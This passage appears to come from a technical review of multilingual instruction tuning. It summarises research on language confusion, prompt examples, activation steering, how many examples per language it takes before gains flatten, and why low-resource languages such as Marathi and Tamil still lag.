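The early studies therefore probably measured two different gains. Llama 2 strongly tended to reply in English, and a few hundred Spanish conversations did much to correct this. That also fits Kew and colleagues' finding that the gains were large in dialogue but small or absent in tests with fixed answers. PaLM 2 already replied in the right language, so the gain was in the quality of its answers. A developer can find out which gain to expect by tuning on English alone and checking which language the model replies in.

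### When the language improves but the answers don't

Other experiments confirm that a model can get much better at replying in the right language without giving much better answers. This happened with Poro, the Finnish model, when its developers added about 400 Finnish examples. In *LENS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in Chinese. They further tuned instruction-tuned Llama models on multilingual data in two ways, called xSFT and xSFT-Full, and GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 10.

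| Model and further tuning | Replies in Chinese | Quality in Chinese | Quality in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 43.75% | 2.72 | 6.99 |
| Llama 3 8B, xSFT | 88.75% | 2.94 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, xSFT-Full | 92.50% | 4.44 | 5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 93.75% | 5.38 | 7.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, xSFT | 90.00% | 3.32 | 5.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, xSFT-Full | 92.50% | 4.18 | 6.02 |

With xSFT, Llama 3 replied in Chinese twice as often, but the quality of its responses hardly changed. The drop in English suggests that the model lost some general ability while it learned to reply in Chinese, probably because the new training data were worse than Meta's own. Llama 3.1 already replied in Chinese, and both kinds of tuning only made it worse. So a multilingual dataset that helps a model with severe language confusion can harm a model without it.

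In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off for four small open models. They tuned each one separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Ordinary tuning on instruction data raised the share of responses free of language confusion from 96.7% to 99.1% when English words weren't counted as errors. But average accuracy on a set of general tests, many of them in English, fell from 58.4% to 50.7%.

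They then tried a much narrower correction. Their method finds the first wrong-language token in a response and takes the 16 most likely tokens at that point. It lowers the probability of those that lead into the wrong language and raises that of the others. After this training, 99.2% of responses were free of language confusion, and accuracy stayed at 58.1%. Training can evidently correct the reply language while changing almost nothing else.

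A developer also can't use language confusion to judge how well task performance transfers between languages, or the reverse. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models with at most four billion parameters and found no consistent link between the two. They call language confusion "a distinct challenge".

### Examples in the prompt instead of tuning

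If a few examples mainly bring out an ability the model already has, it should be possible to bring out that ability without any training. In-context learning can test this, because the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. The model must already have had any ability it then shows by the end of pretraining.

Marchisio and colleagues gave the base version of Command R five example prompts with answers. Its line-level pass rate rose from 86.2% to 99.0% when the prompt and reply were in the same language, slightly above the score after multilingual tuning. When the prompt was in English and the reply had to be in another language, the rate reached 95.0%, well above the 78% that either kind of tuning achieved.

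The examples showed the model what kind of task to perform. It could not simply copy their language, because they were never in the language it had to write in. Without the examples, the base model often translated a non-English instruction instead of answering it, which may account for many of its wrong-language responses. Philippy and colleagues also found that examples in the test language gave the best results in only about 24% of cases across seven tasks, most of them classification or multiple choice.

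Examples in the prompt can also do harm. When Marchisio and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Command R one example in another language, its pass rate on prompts written in the language it was supposed to reply in fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. The model had already learned to match the language of the prompt, and the example made that language ambiguous.

A high pass rate doesn't show whether the answers are as good as a tuned model's. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared the two approaches in English, Spanish, French and Basque. The prompt contained a general instruction and three examples, translated into the test language. The Basque model was Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to that language. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5.

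| Latxa 3.1 8B in Basque | Average quality | Replying in Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.98 | 4.59 |
| Base model, three examples in the prompt | 3.99 | 4.89 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 4.57 | 4.93 |

The three examples closed almost 90% of the gap in reply language but less than two thirds of the gap in quality. The largest remaining difference was in depth, where the tuned model scored 4.44 and the base model with examples 3.55. Basque is a favourable case for reply language because the developers had adapted the base model to it, but the averages for Spanish and French show the same pattern. The examples raised the language score there from 4.39 to 4.87, close to the tuned models' 4.94, while a clear difference in quality remained.

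Model size mattered a lot. In English, examples raised the quality of Llama 3.2 1B only from 1.99 to 2.70, while the tuned version scored 4.20. More examples helped in some cases. With six examples, EuroLLM 9B came within 0.06 points of its tuned version in French, but with 24, its Spanish results fell sharply.

The tuned models had learned from far more than three examples, and the Llama models had also gone through preference optimization, so the comparison can't be used to estimate what a few dozen tuning examples would add. It does show that models need very little teaching to reply in the right language, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but need more to give thorough answers.

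### A rule that links prompt and reply

Kew and colleagues propose a mapping from prompt language to response language, which a model can't learn clearly from English-only data. When every prompt and response is in English, "answer in English" fits the data as well as "answer in the language of the prompt". A Spanish prompt with a Spanish response fits only the second rule.

This would explain why a small number of examples can be enough and why the benefit extends to held-out languages, since a model that has learned the rule from Spanish can apply it to German. It also fits the Command R results, where the mixture helped when the prompt was in the reply language but not when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. But the rule does not explain better answers, so it probably can't account for the PaLM 2 gains. Chirkova and Nikoulina also found that adding languages to the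 tuning data did not improve factual accuracy.

### Does training need to penalize the wrong language?

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, propose that the training objective is at fault. In ordinary tuning, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each token is

$$-\log p(\text{correct token}).$$

The training loss rewards the model for giving the correct token a high probability but does not specifically penalize wrong-language tokens. Lee and colleagues tracked the SmolLM2 and OLMo 2 model families through pretraining and found that the loss fell steadily both for Korean responses and for versions of them with English or Chinese words mixed in, so the models had not learned to disfavour mixed text.

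They then tuned the instruction-tuned versions on about 10,000 Korean prompts with ORPO, which adds a penalty for a rejected response, here an English one. But their comparison with ordinary tuning suggests the penalty was unnecessary. The table shows how often OLMo 2 7B responded almost entirely in Korean. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

| Temperature | Before Korean tuning | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with a penalty |
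|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

This is not very surprising, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of a Korean word lowers that of the alternatives, including English ones. The penalty made the model assign a lower probability to mixed-language text but had no visible effect on what it wrote. The more important cause of language confusion seems to be a lack of examples whose right answer is not in English.

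### Where the switch to English happens

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from translation that models convert a common internal form into a particular language. If they translate this way, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each language separately. The sum of one score for the source language and one for the target language explained 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's translation quality. The target language mattered much more than the source, which suggests that writing in a language is harder for the model than understanding it. The quality measure may exaggerate this difference, because it counts exact matches with a reference translation.

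Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the point where this conversion fails in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They used a tool that shows which tokens the model favours at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the model went on to answer correctly in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In correct responses, tokens in the target language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but this did not happen when the model was about to switch to English.

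They also tested how much depends on the first wrong token by replacing it with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have chosen, then letting the original model continue. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version. Much of the confusion therefore comes from a single wrong token, after which the model continues in English. The remaining gap shows that the model often makes the same mistake again later in the response.

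These slips tend to occur where the model is unsure what to write next. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine switches to English in Chinese responses and found that the model was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average at those points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The sample is small, but Command R also produced more stray words at higher temperatures.

Nie and colleagues found that confusion depended heavily on a small number of neurons in the last layers, most of which mattered much less in the multilingually tuned model. Editing only 100 neurons in the original model reduced confusion about as much as multilingual tuning did in most languages, without harming the model's general ability. So tuning may need to change very little in a model to fix its reply language.

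### Steering the language from inside

The strongest evidence that the model already has what it needs comes from steering, which means changing its internal activity while it writes. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, first fed the model translations of the same sentences in many languages. For each language $l$, they averaged the model's activity at every layer to get a vector $v_l$. They then subtracted the average over all languages, which leaves what is particular to that language:

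$$r_l = v_l - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L} v_k$$

$L$ is the set of languages. To make a model answer a French prompt in German, they add the German direction and subtract the French one:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{German}} - r_{\text{French}}}{\lVert r_{\text{German}} - r_{\text{French}}\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at a given layer, $\hat{h}$ is the activity after steering, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. This basic version needs no instruction examples and no training.

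They tested steering on questions in seven languages, each with an instruction to answer in a different language. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the share of lines in the requested language from 33.1% to 93.7%. The share of questions answered correctly in that language rose much less, from 16.6% to 25.4%, so many of the added replies were in the right language but wrong. Steering did not seem to damage the model's knowledge, since its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in five languages changed by at most 0.4 points.

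Steering has limits as a substitute for tuning. When Gemma 2 2B only had to answer in the language of the prompt, basic steering left its line-level pass rate at about 88%. A version of steering learned from 4,400 instruction examples raised the rate to 98.1%. The directions are present in the model without multilingual tuning, but examples can still help the model use them.

### Language confusion in newer models

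Newer models rarely answer a simple prompt entirely in the wrong language. In tests by Sterz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had line-level pass rates above 98% when the prompt was in the same language as the expected reply. Stray words are a more common problem. When Choo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B on such prompts, 96.1% of responses were free of language confusion if English words were allowed, but only 83.5% if they were not. The stricter figure overstates the problem, since Korean and Japanese writers often use English abbreviations and technical terms.

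Large commercial models make fewer such errors. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports the share of responses on a translation test that contain characters from the wrong script. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

| Model | Wrong Chinese or Japanese characters | Wrong Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
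| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Small open models still do badly when a prompt in one language asks for a reply in another, especially if the prompt is not in English. With English prompts, Sterz and colleagues measured pass rates of 91.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 92.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 81.8% for Gemma 2 2B. On their test with prompts in other languages, the rates fell to 33.1%, 58.0% and 35.7%. Mixtures like those in the early studies would probably not help much, because they pair each prompt with a response in the same language. Developers who want a model to answer a French prompt in German may need to train it on such examples.

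## How many examples it takes before gains flatten

For open-ended chat in languages the base model already handles well, gains usually flatten after a few hundred examples per language. Small models can keep improving at maths well beyond that, and a few thousand examples can still help in languages where the base model is weak. The clearest figures come from Shimabucoro and colleagues, who kept the languages fixed and varied the number of examples in each. Dhaliwal and colleagues varied the number of languages, up to ten, but kept the number of examples in each fixed, so their results can't show where gains flatten as examples are added.

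### A ninth of the data

For an early study, *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) machine-translated Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 English instructions with model-written answers, into eight languages. They compared four ways to support all nine languages. One unit of compute here is the amount needed to tune one model on 52,000 examples.

| Approach | Examples in each language | Training cost |
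|---|---|---|
| Nine separate models | 52,000 | 9 |
| One model, full multilingual set | 52,000 | 9 |
| One model, random sample of the multilingual set | about 5,800 | 1 |
| One model, English only | 52,000 in English, none in the others | 1 |

GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 50 prompts in each test language, and any answer in the wrong language got a zero. With LoRA, the single model tuned on the full set generally matched or beat the separate models, which took the same total compute to train. Across five base models of about seven billion parameters and six test languages, the separate models came first in only two of 30 comparisons. With full tuning, separate models generally did better at that size.

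The random sample had a ninth as much data as the full set, but it sometimes matched the separate models and came first in four of the 30 comparisons. Using the full set improved results only slightly overall. Tuning on English alone used the same amount of data as the sample but gave very low scores in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese.

The sample did better than the full set in Bengali and Norwegian, two languages that Chen and colleagues left out of the tuning data. They suggest that the longer training on the full set overfitted the models to the tuning languages. They tested nothing between zero and 5,800 examples per language, so the gains may have flattened with far fewer examples.

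### A 7B model that needed a large set

Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* that about 1,000 examples per language were not enough for a seven-billion-parameter model. The model was partway through pretraining, after a trillion tokens in the 24 official languages of the European Union, and about 44% of its pretraining data was English.

They tuned it in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish on two datasets. LIMA has 1,030 examples, which they translated with DeepL. Bactrian-X has about 64,000 translated instructions per language, with answers by GPT-3.5. From each dataset they made single-language sets, a parallel set with every example in all five languages, and a sampled set with each example in only one language. They also made versions without English, and a small version of Bactrian-X with 1,030 examples per language.

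GPT-4 rated the responses in 80 two-turn conversations per language on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows results for the 7B model with the large dataset, averaged over the five languages and both turns.

| Tuning data from Bactrian-X | Examples in each tuning language | Total | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64,000 | 64,000 | 3.26 |
| Italian only | 64,000 | 64,000 | 3.26 |
| German only | 64,000 | 64,000 | 3.49 |
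| Five languages, sampled | 12,800 | 64,000 | 3.20 |
| Five languages, parallel | 64,000 | 320,000 | 3.66 |

The parallel set gave the best average, but the sampled set did no better than English alone. Going from 12,800 to 64,000 examples per language raised the score by almost half a point, so gains had not flattened by 12,800. However, the total training data also grew fivefold.

Weber and colleagues report gains of up to 9.9% from parallel data. That largest gain is 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, the difference between the model trained on the parallel set and the one trained on Italian alone on the first turn of each conversation. Over both turns, the difference was only about 0.4 points. Human raters supported the general finding. On German prompts, they preferred the parallel model to the German-only model in 63% of 242 judgments.

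The difference between the two datasets was much larger. When tuned on the four languages other than English, the model averaged 2.22 with the parallel version of LIMA (4,120 examples) and 3.51 with Bactrian-X (256,000 examples). The untuned model scored about 1.1. Weber and colleagues call this a counter-example to the superficial alignment hypothesis because a small, carefully chosen set did not turn the model into a good assistant.

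The number of examples mattered, because the small version of Bactrian-X did worse than the large one. But the small version also beat LIMA, so size was not the only cause. LIMA's answers average 419 words and those in Bactrian-X only 90, and a weak model may find short answers easier to imitate.

The counter-example is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the model had learned few abilities in pretraining that tuning could bring out. Even with 320,000 examples, it averaged only about 1.3 in maths.

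Weber and colleagues also tuned Mixtral 8x7B, a larger and more capable model, which scored well with both small datasets. Multilingual data improved its average score fairly consistently, even when a sampled set contained only 206 examples per language. This suggests that better base models need fewer examples. But they never tuned Mixtral on the large dataset because of the cost, so it might also have improved further with more data.

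### From 100 to 5,000 examples per language

Neither of those studies covered more than a few dataset sizes. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested eight, from 0 to 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, added to 10,000 English examples. They did this separately for chat, maths and summarization. The table leaves out the runs with 1,000 examples and shows averages over eight languages, including English and three held-out languages. Chat scores are ratings from 1 to 5, and maths scores are percentages of correct answers.

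| Model and task | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 35B, chat | 4.26 | 4.32 | 4.34 | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| Aya 23 7B, chat | 3.64 | 3.68 | 3.71 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.01 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Aya 23 35B, maths | 62 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| Aya 23 7B, maths | 25 | 32 | 34 | 37 | 37 | 39 | 41 |
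| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 19 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 43 | 40 |

The smaller Aya model stopped improving at about 400 examples per language in both chat and summarization. The larger model had little to gain at any point, and Shimabucoro and colleagues put its plateau at 200 to 400 examples for all three tasks.

These plateaus are less precise than they look. The smaller Aya model tuned on English alone scored 3.64, 3.71 and 3.74 in three reported results, one for each set of languages added later, so chance can shift a score by about 0.1 points. The rise from 3.64 to 3.88 is probably real but may be overstated, and none of the larger model's gains is clearly bigger than the noise. Llama's dip at 400 examples is probably noise too.

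In maths, the smaller Aya model made three quarters of its total gain with the first 400 examples per language, though it was still improving at 5,000, the most that the researchers tried. Between 400 and 5,000 examples, the gains came mostly from Japanese, where accuracy rose from 25% to 35%, and Chinese, where it rose from 29% to 46%. Accuracy rose only from 52% to 55% in Spanish and not at all in French. A developer who needed only Spanish and French could have stopped at 400.

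Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. Its maths accuracy doubled with the first 100 examples per language and then fluctuated without a clear trend. In Portuguese it rose from 20% to 54%, even though none of the examples were in Portuguese. Such a small number of examples is unlikely to have taught Llama much maths, and it certainly didn't teach it Portuguese. The examples probably helped Llama use abilities it already had.

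More examples don't help every language. In a separate chat experiment, adding 5,000 examples each in Spanish and French did not improve responses in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The smaller Aya model's average rating in those four languages went from 3.48 to 3.33. With Japanese and Chinese examples instead, that average rose from 3.40 to 3.63.

The plateaus may also shift when a model learns several tasks at once, as most assistants do. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained the smaller Aya model on all three tasks together, its maths accuracy swung between 12% and 34% as they added data, with no plateau. The larger model's accuracy rose fairly steadily from 59% to 69%. Developers of small general assistants therefore can't assume that 400 examples will be enough for every task.

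### Two thousand Tamil examples

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) tested larger numbers of examples on much newer models. It studied decision models, which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, for example to route customer requests or block harmful ones. The researchers tuned three base models on 24,000 items for one pass, replacing 0, 2,000 or 8,000 of the English items with items in one other language. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was in that language than in English.

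| Base model and language | No items | 2,000 items | 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Malay | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, Tamil | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Tamil | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Extra data helped mainly where the gap was large. With Qwen3.8, the first 2,000 Tamil items narrowed the gap by 5.7 points, or almost 3 points per thousand. The next 6,000 narrowed it by 2 points, or about 0.3 per thousand. Thai stopped improving at 2,000 items.

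In Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, where the gap was small from the start, the largest gain was 2.3 points, for Malay with 2,000 items. More than half of that gain disappeared with 8,000 items. Du and colleagues treat differences under 1.5 points as noise, so these languages may have gained little. With Gemma 4, no language improved by more than 1.5 points.

Much more data did not close the gap either. When Du and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5 on a mixture of English and 13 other languages, its Tamil gap was 12.5 points with 24,000 items and still 9.6 points with 12 times as many. Two published decision models built on Qwen3.5 have an average gap of only 4.6 points, so this is not a hard limit of the base model, but their developers have not disclosed the training mixtures.

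A model can learn some of what it needs for a task in Tamil from English examples of the same task. Adding English maths problems to the training data, with no Tamil ones, raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil maths from 55.7% to 84.3%. Replacing 2,000 training items with Tamil items from other tasks made no clear difference to maths accuracy, but raised accuracy by about 8 points on the tasks the Tamil items covered.

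English task data can also reduce accuracy in other languages. In one task, the model had to judge whether a text was relevant to a search query. Adding English examples of this task cut accuracy in Tamil from 93.7% to 67.0%, and including 2,000 Tamil items from other tasks raised it only to 72.0%. Accuracy in English changed by less than three points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

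These models choose an option instead of writing a reply, so they can't answer in the wrong language. The few examples that teach a chat model to reply in the right language would not raise this score. This may be one reason the useful amounts were thousands of examples rather than hundreds.

### Flattening points compared

The table collects the results on the number of examples. The share is the portion of the training data that is non-English, or that is in the language named. Counts and shares that the studies don't give directly are calculated from dataset sizes.

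| Study | Model | Task | Where gains flattened | Examples per language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | Chat | Most of the gain came with the first step | 3 or 4 | 1% |
| Kew and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Chat | After two added languages | 200 | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Several models of about 7B | Chat | At or before the smallest amount tested | 5,800 | 89% |
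| Weber and colleagues | 7B model for EU languages | Chat | Not by the largest amount tested | 64,000 | 80% |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Aya 23 35B | Chat, maths and summarization | Little gain at any point | 200 to 400 | 7% to 14% |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Aya 23 7B | Chat and summarization | Clear plateau | 400 | 14% |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Aya 23 7B | Maths | Slower after 400, still rising at the end | 5,000 | 67% |
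| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | After the first step | 100 | 4% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.8 27B | Choosing options in Thai | Clear plateau | 2,000 | 8% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.8 27B | Choosing options in Tamil | Slower after 2,000, still rising at the end | 8,000 | 33% |

The number of examples per language ranges from three to more than 64,000, so no single figure applies to every model. The multilingual share of the training set is an even worse guide, because 10% means 100 examples in a set of 1,000 but 50,000 in a set of 500,000, and it leaves out how many languages those examples cover.

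The quality of the base model explains much of the variation. PaLM 2, Mixtral and the larger Aya model needed few examples or gained little from more, while the partly trained 7B model kept improving. The task also matters, since the smaller Aya model needed far more examples for maths than for chat.

Smaller differences between rows are less informative because the studies trained for different lengths of time. The PaLM 2 experiment repeated each example up to about 55 times, while Du and colleagues trained on each example once. Kew and colleagues increased the number of languages and the number of examples at the same time, so their plateau may reflect either.

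### What a budget of 10,000 examples buys

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 examples in total and wants to support five languages besides English. If a share $p$ of the $N$ examples is divided equally among $L$ languages, each gets

$$n = \frac{pN}{L}.$$

At 1%, for example, that is $0.01 \times 10{,}000 / 5 = 20$.

| Non-English share | Examples in each of five languages | English examples left |
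|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 9,900 |
| 6% | 120 | 9,400 |
| 10% | 200 | 9,000 |

With 20 examples per language, the developer has five or six times as many as the PaLM 2 experiment used. That may be enough for a strong multilingual base model that only needs to behave the same way in every language. But the PaLM 2 run may have trained on about 200 examples per language, counting repeats. Matching that with 20 examples would take ten passes through the data, more than most of the later studies used.

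With 120 examples per language, the developer would have more than the number at which Llama 3.1 8B doubled its maths accuracy. A share of 6% is also close to the first step in Kew and colleagues' experiments, which greatly improved Llama 2's conversation in other languages. Their 200 examples were all in Spanish, while the developer would have 600 in five languages. This is probably enough to get most models to reply in the right language.

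Spending 10% of a 10,000-example budget on five languages gives 200 examples per language, the lower end of the range in which the larger Aya model levelled off. The smaller model needed about 400 per language for chat, which would take 2,000 examples, or 20% of the budget. Even with 400 per language, maths in Japanese or Chinese could still improve.

An equal split is also wasteful if the base model is much weaker in one of the five languages. If the model is weak in Tamil but good in the other four, the developer could use 800 of the same 1,000 examples for Tamil and 50 for each of the others. The results from Du and colleagues support such a split, though they tested larger amounts and a different kind of task. Before paying for any examples, the developer should tune the model on English alone and measure how far each language falls behind.

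### What developers use in practice

Some recent training mixtures contain far more non-English data than the amounts at which these gains flattened. The collection by Baiamonte and colleagues has 502,818 examples, about 31% of them in English. German, Spanish, French and Italian have about 86,500 each, more than 200 times the 400 at which the smaller Aya model levelled off in chat.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the collection covers many tasks. Each of the four languages has about 12,000 everyday dialogues, 15,000 examples of following explicit constraints and 14,400 summaries. These counts are still at least 30 times the amounts at which the smaller Aya model stopped improving in chat and summarization.

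*The Art of Asking* (2025) describes a research mixture of about 590,000 examples for Command R7B, a base model pretrained on 23 languages. About 48% of the examples came from new multilingual prompt sets, and most of the rest were in English. Cohere's earlier experiment with Command R used 10% non-English data. These mixtures are too few to establish what developers usually do, but they show how much the multilingual share can vary.

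Developers may have good reasons to add examples after gains flatten. Machine translation makes extra examples cheap, and a general assistant has to handle more tasks than any of these experiments covered. When Baiamonte and colleagues tripled their collection to 1.6 million examples by adding existing datasets, most of them multilingual, the average multilingual score rose for five of their nine base models, by 0.1 to 5.1 points, and fell for the other four. EuroLLM 9B's score fell from 59.1 to 50.0. Adding whatever multilingual data is available can therefore make a model worse. The drop doesn't prove that 500,000 examples were already enough, because the added data differed in kind and quality from the original collection.

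## Which languages still lag and why

In current open models, the languages that lag furthest are mostly those with little text on the web, and more instruction data would close only part of the gap. A few examples can get a model to answer in the right language and the expected form, but they can't teach it to write a language that was rare in its pretraining data or give it facts that were missing from that data. In the most thorough experiment on this question, which used Basque, a large amount of ordinary Basque text made the biggest difference.

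### The weakest languages in recent models

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 open models on school maths in 15 languages. A program filled each of 100 problem templates with 20 sets of names and numbers so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the arithmetic is the same in every language. The study ran 11 of the models both with and without reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering), making 46 runs in total.

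Marathi had the worst results in 24 of these runs, Icelandic in 13 and Estonian in seven. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | English | Average of the other 14 | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 98.0 | 94.7 | 90.2 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 97.5 | 92.8 | 89.5 (Icelandic) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.5 | 90.7 | 86.7 (Marathi) |
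| Qwen3.5 4B, reasoning | 97.5 | 89.3 | 66.2 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3.5 4B, no reasoning | 93.7 | 76.9 | 35.7 (Marathi) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 19.3 (Estonian) |
| EuroLLM 22B | 63.0 | 50.1 | 2.1 (Marathi) |

The best open models have nearly closed the gap on this test, but small ones have not. Larger models can lag too. Olmo 3.1 32B is about as large as Qwen3 32B, yet it scored 77 points lower in Estonian than in English. Even widely spoken languages can lag. EuroLLM could solve almost nothing in Marathi, which has more than 80 million speakers, probably because the model focuses on European languages.

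These figures probably understate the lag in everyday use. School maths requires little writing skill and no local knowledge, and Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is usable in a language. They tested no closed models, so the results don't show how far the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lag.

### What predicts the gap

To find out what makes a language hard, Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the answers. If $\pi$ is the probability of a correct answer, its main terms are

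$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = 1.77\,S + 0.77\,R + 0.67\,T - 0.25\,D - 0.27\,SR - 0.20\,RT + \dots$$

$S$ is the size of the model, $R$ is the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl (a public copy of much of the web), and $D$ is how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average, with size and page count on a logarithmic scale. $T$ is 1 with reasoning and 0 without.

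One standard deviation of $R$ is about a sevenfold difference in web pages. If a model of average size, about seven billion parameters, answers 80% of problems correctly in one language without reasoning, the formula predicts about 65% in a language with a seventh as many pages and an equally distant grammar. For a 25-billion-parameter model that also starts from 80%, it predicts about 71%, because the negative $SR$ term makes web text matter less as models grow. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a quarter to a third of that narrowing is an artefact, since large models are already close to 100% in the best-served languages and have little room to improve there. They also estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model does about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English.

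Larger model size did not reduce the penalty for languages with a distant grammar. Reasoning seemed to reduce it slightly, but the effect disappeared in some other versions of the analysis.

The features of a language explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. For example, the formula implies that Apertus 70B, a Swiss multilingual model, would score about 75% in English, but it scored 23%. Developers should therefore test the specific model rather than rely on the general pattern. Even ten templates in a new language cut the average prediction error from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

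The analysis can't show whether more instruction data would help. All 35 models were already instruction-tuned, and languages with many web pages probably had more instruction examples too. The page count may therefore reflect the amount of instruction data as well as web data.

### How small the pretraining shares are

Few developers report which languages their pretraining data contains. Kew and colleagues collected figures for three early English-centric models, given here as percentages of documents. The Falcon figures are estimates from a sample of about 320 million web pages.

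| Language | Llama 2 | GPT-3 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70 | 93.69 | 95.75 |
| German | 0.17 | 1.20 | 0.009 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| Slovenian | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Greek | not listed | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Icelandic | not listed | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Hindi | not listed | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

Llama 2's training data had more than 500 English documents for every German one, and about 9,000 for every Slovenian one. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic had too little text to appear on Meta's list of languages. The Falcon sample has only about 320 pages in Hindi.

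Instruction data is tiny even compared with these amounts. Slovenian made up 0.01% of Llama 2's two trillion pretraining tokens, or about 200 million tokens. The 200 conversations that Kew and colleagues added per language come to at most about 200,000 tokens, if each fits into one of their training sequences. It would take a thousand times as many conversations to match the Slovenian text in Llama 2's pretraining data, and even that much text was far too little to make the model's Slovenian as good as its English.

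Newer models with published pretraining data show a similar pattern. English makes up about 90% of the data for the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 families and about 50% for EuroLLM. On the maths test, the average gap between English and the other languages was 42 points for OLMo 2, 25 for Olmo 3, and only 7 for EuroLLM. The comparison is rough because the families also differ in age and instruction tuning. EuroLLM's gap is also small partly because its English score is low.

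### The language of the examples and the language of the user

The PaLM 2 experiments seem to contradict all this. Shaham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining data and how well instruction tuning in that language transferred to others.

They also tuned PaLM 2 separately on Russian, Serbian, Croatian, Slovenian, Polish, Slovak and Czech, and found no clear benefit when languages shared a script or were closely related. Serbian and Russian both use Cyrillic, but tuning on Croatian or Czech, which use the Latin alphabet, helped Russian more than tuning on Serbian did. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, yet tuning on Slovak helped Czech less than tuning on the other languages did.

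The contradiction disappears once we distinguish how useful a language is as training data from how well a model answers in it. Shaham and colleagues measured usefulness as training data, for example whether Hindi examples help a model answer in Spanish. But a person who writes to the model in Hindi needs it to answer well in Hindi. On how well models answer in a given language, Shaham and colleagues agree with the other research, and note that performance generally rises with the language's share of the pretraining data.

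The scores could hardly have shown a lag in the test language, because the comparison model was always PaLM 2 tuned in that same language.

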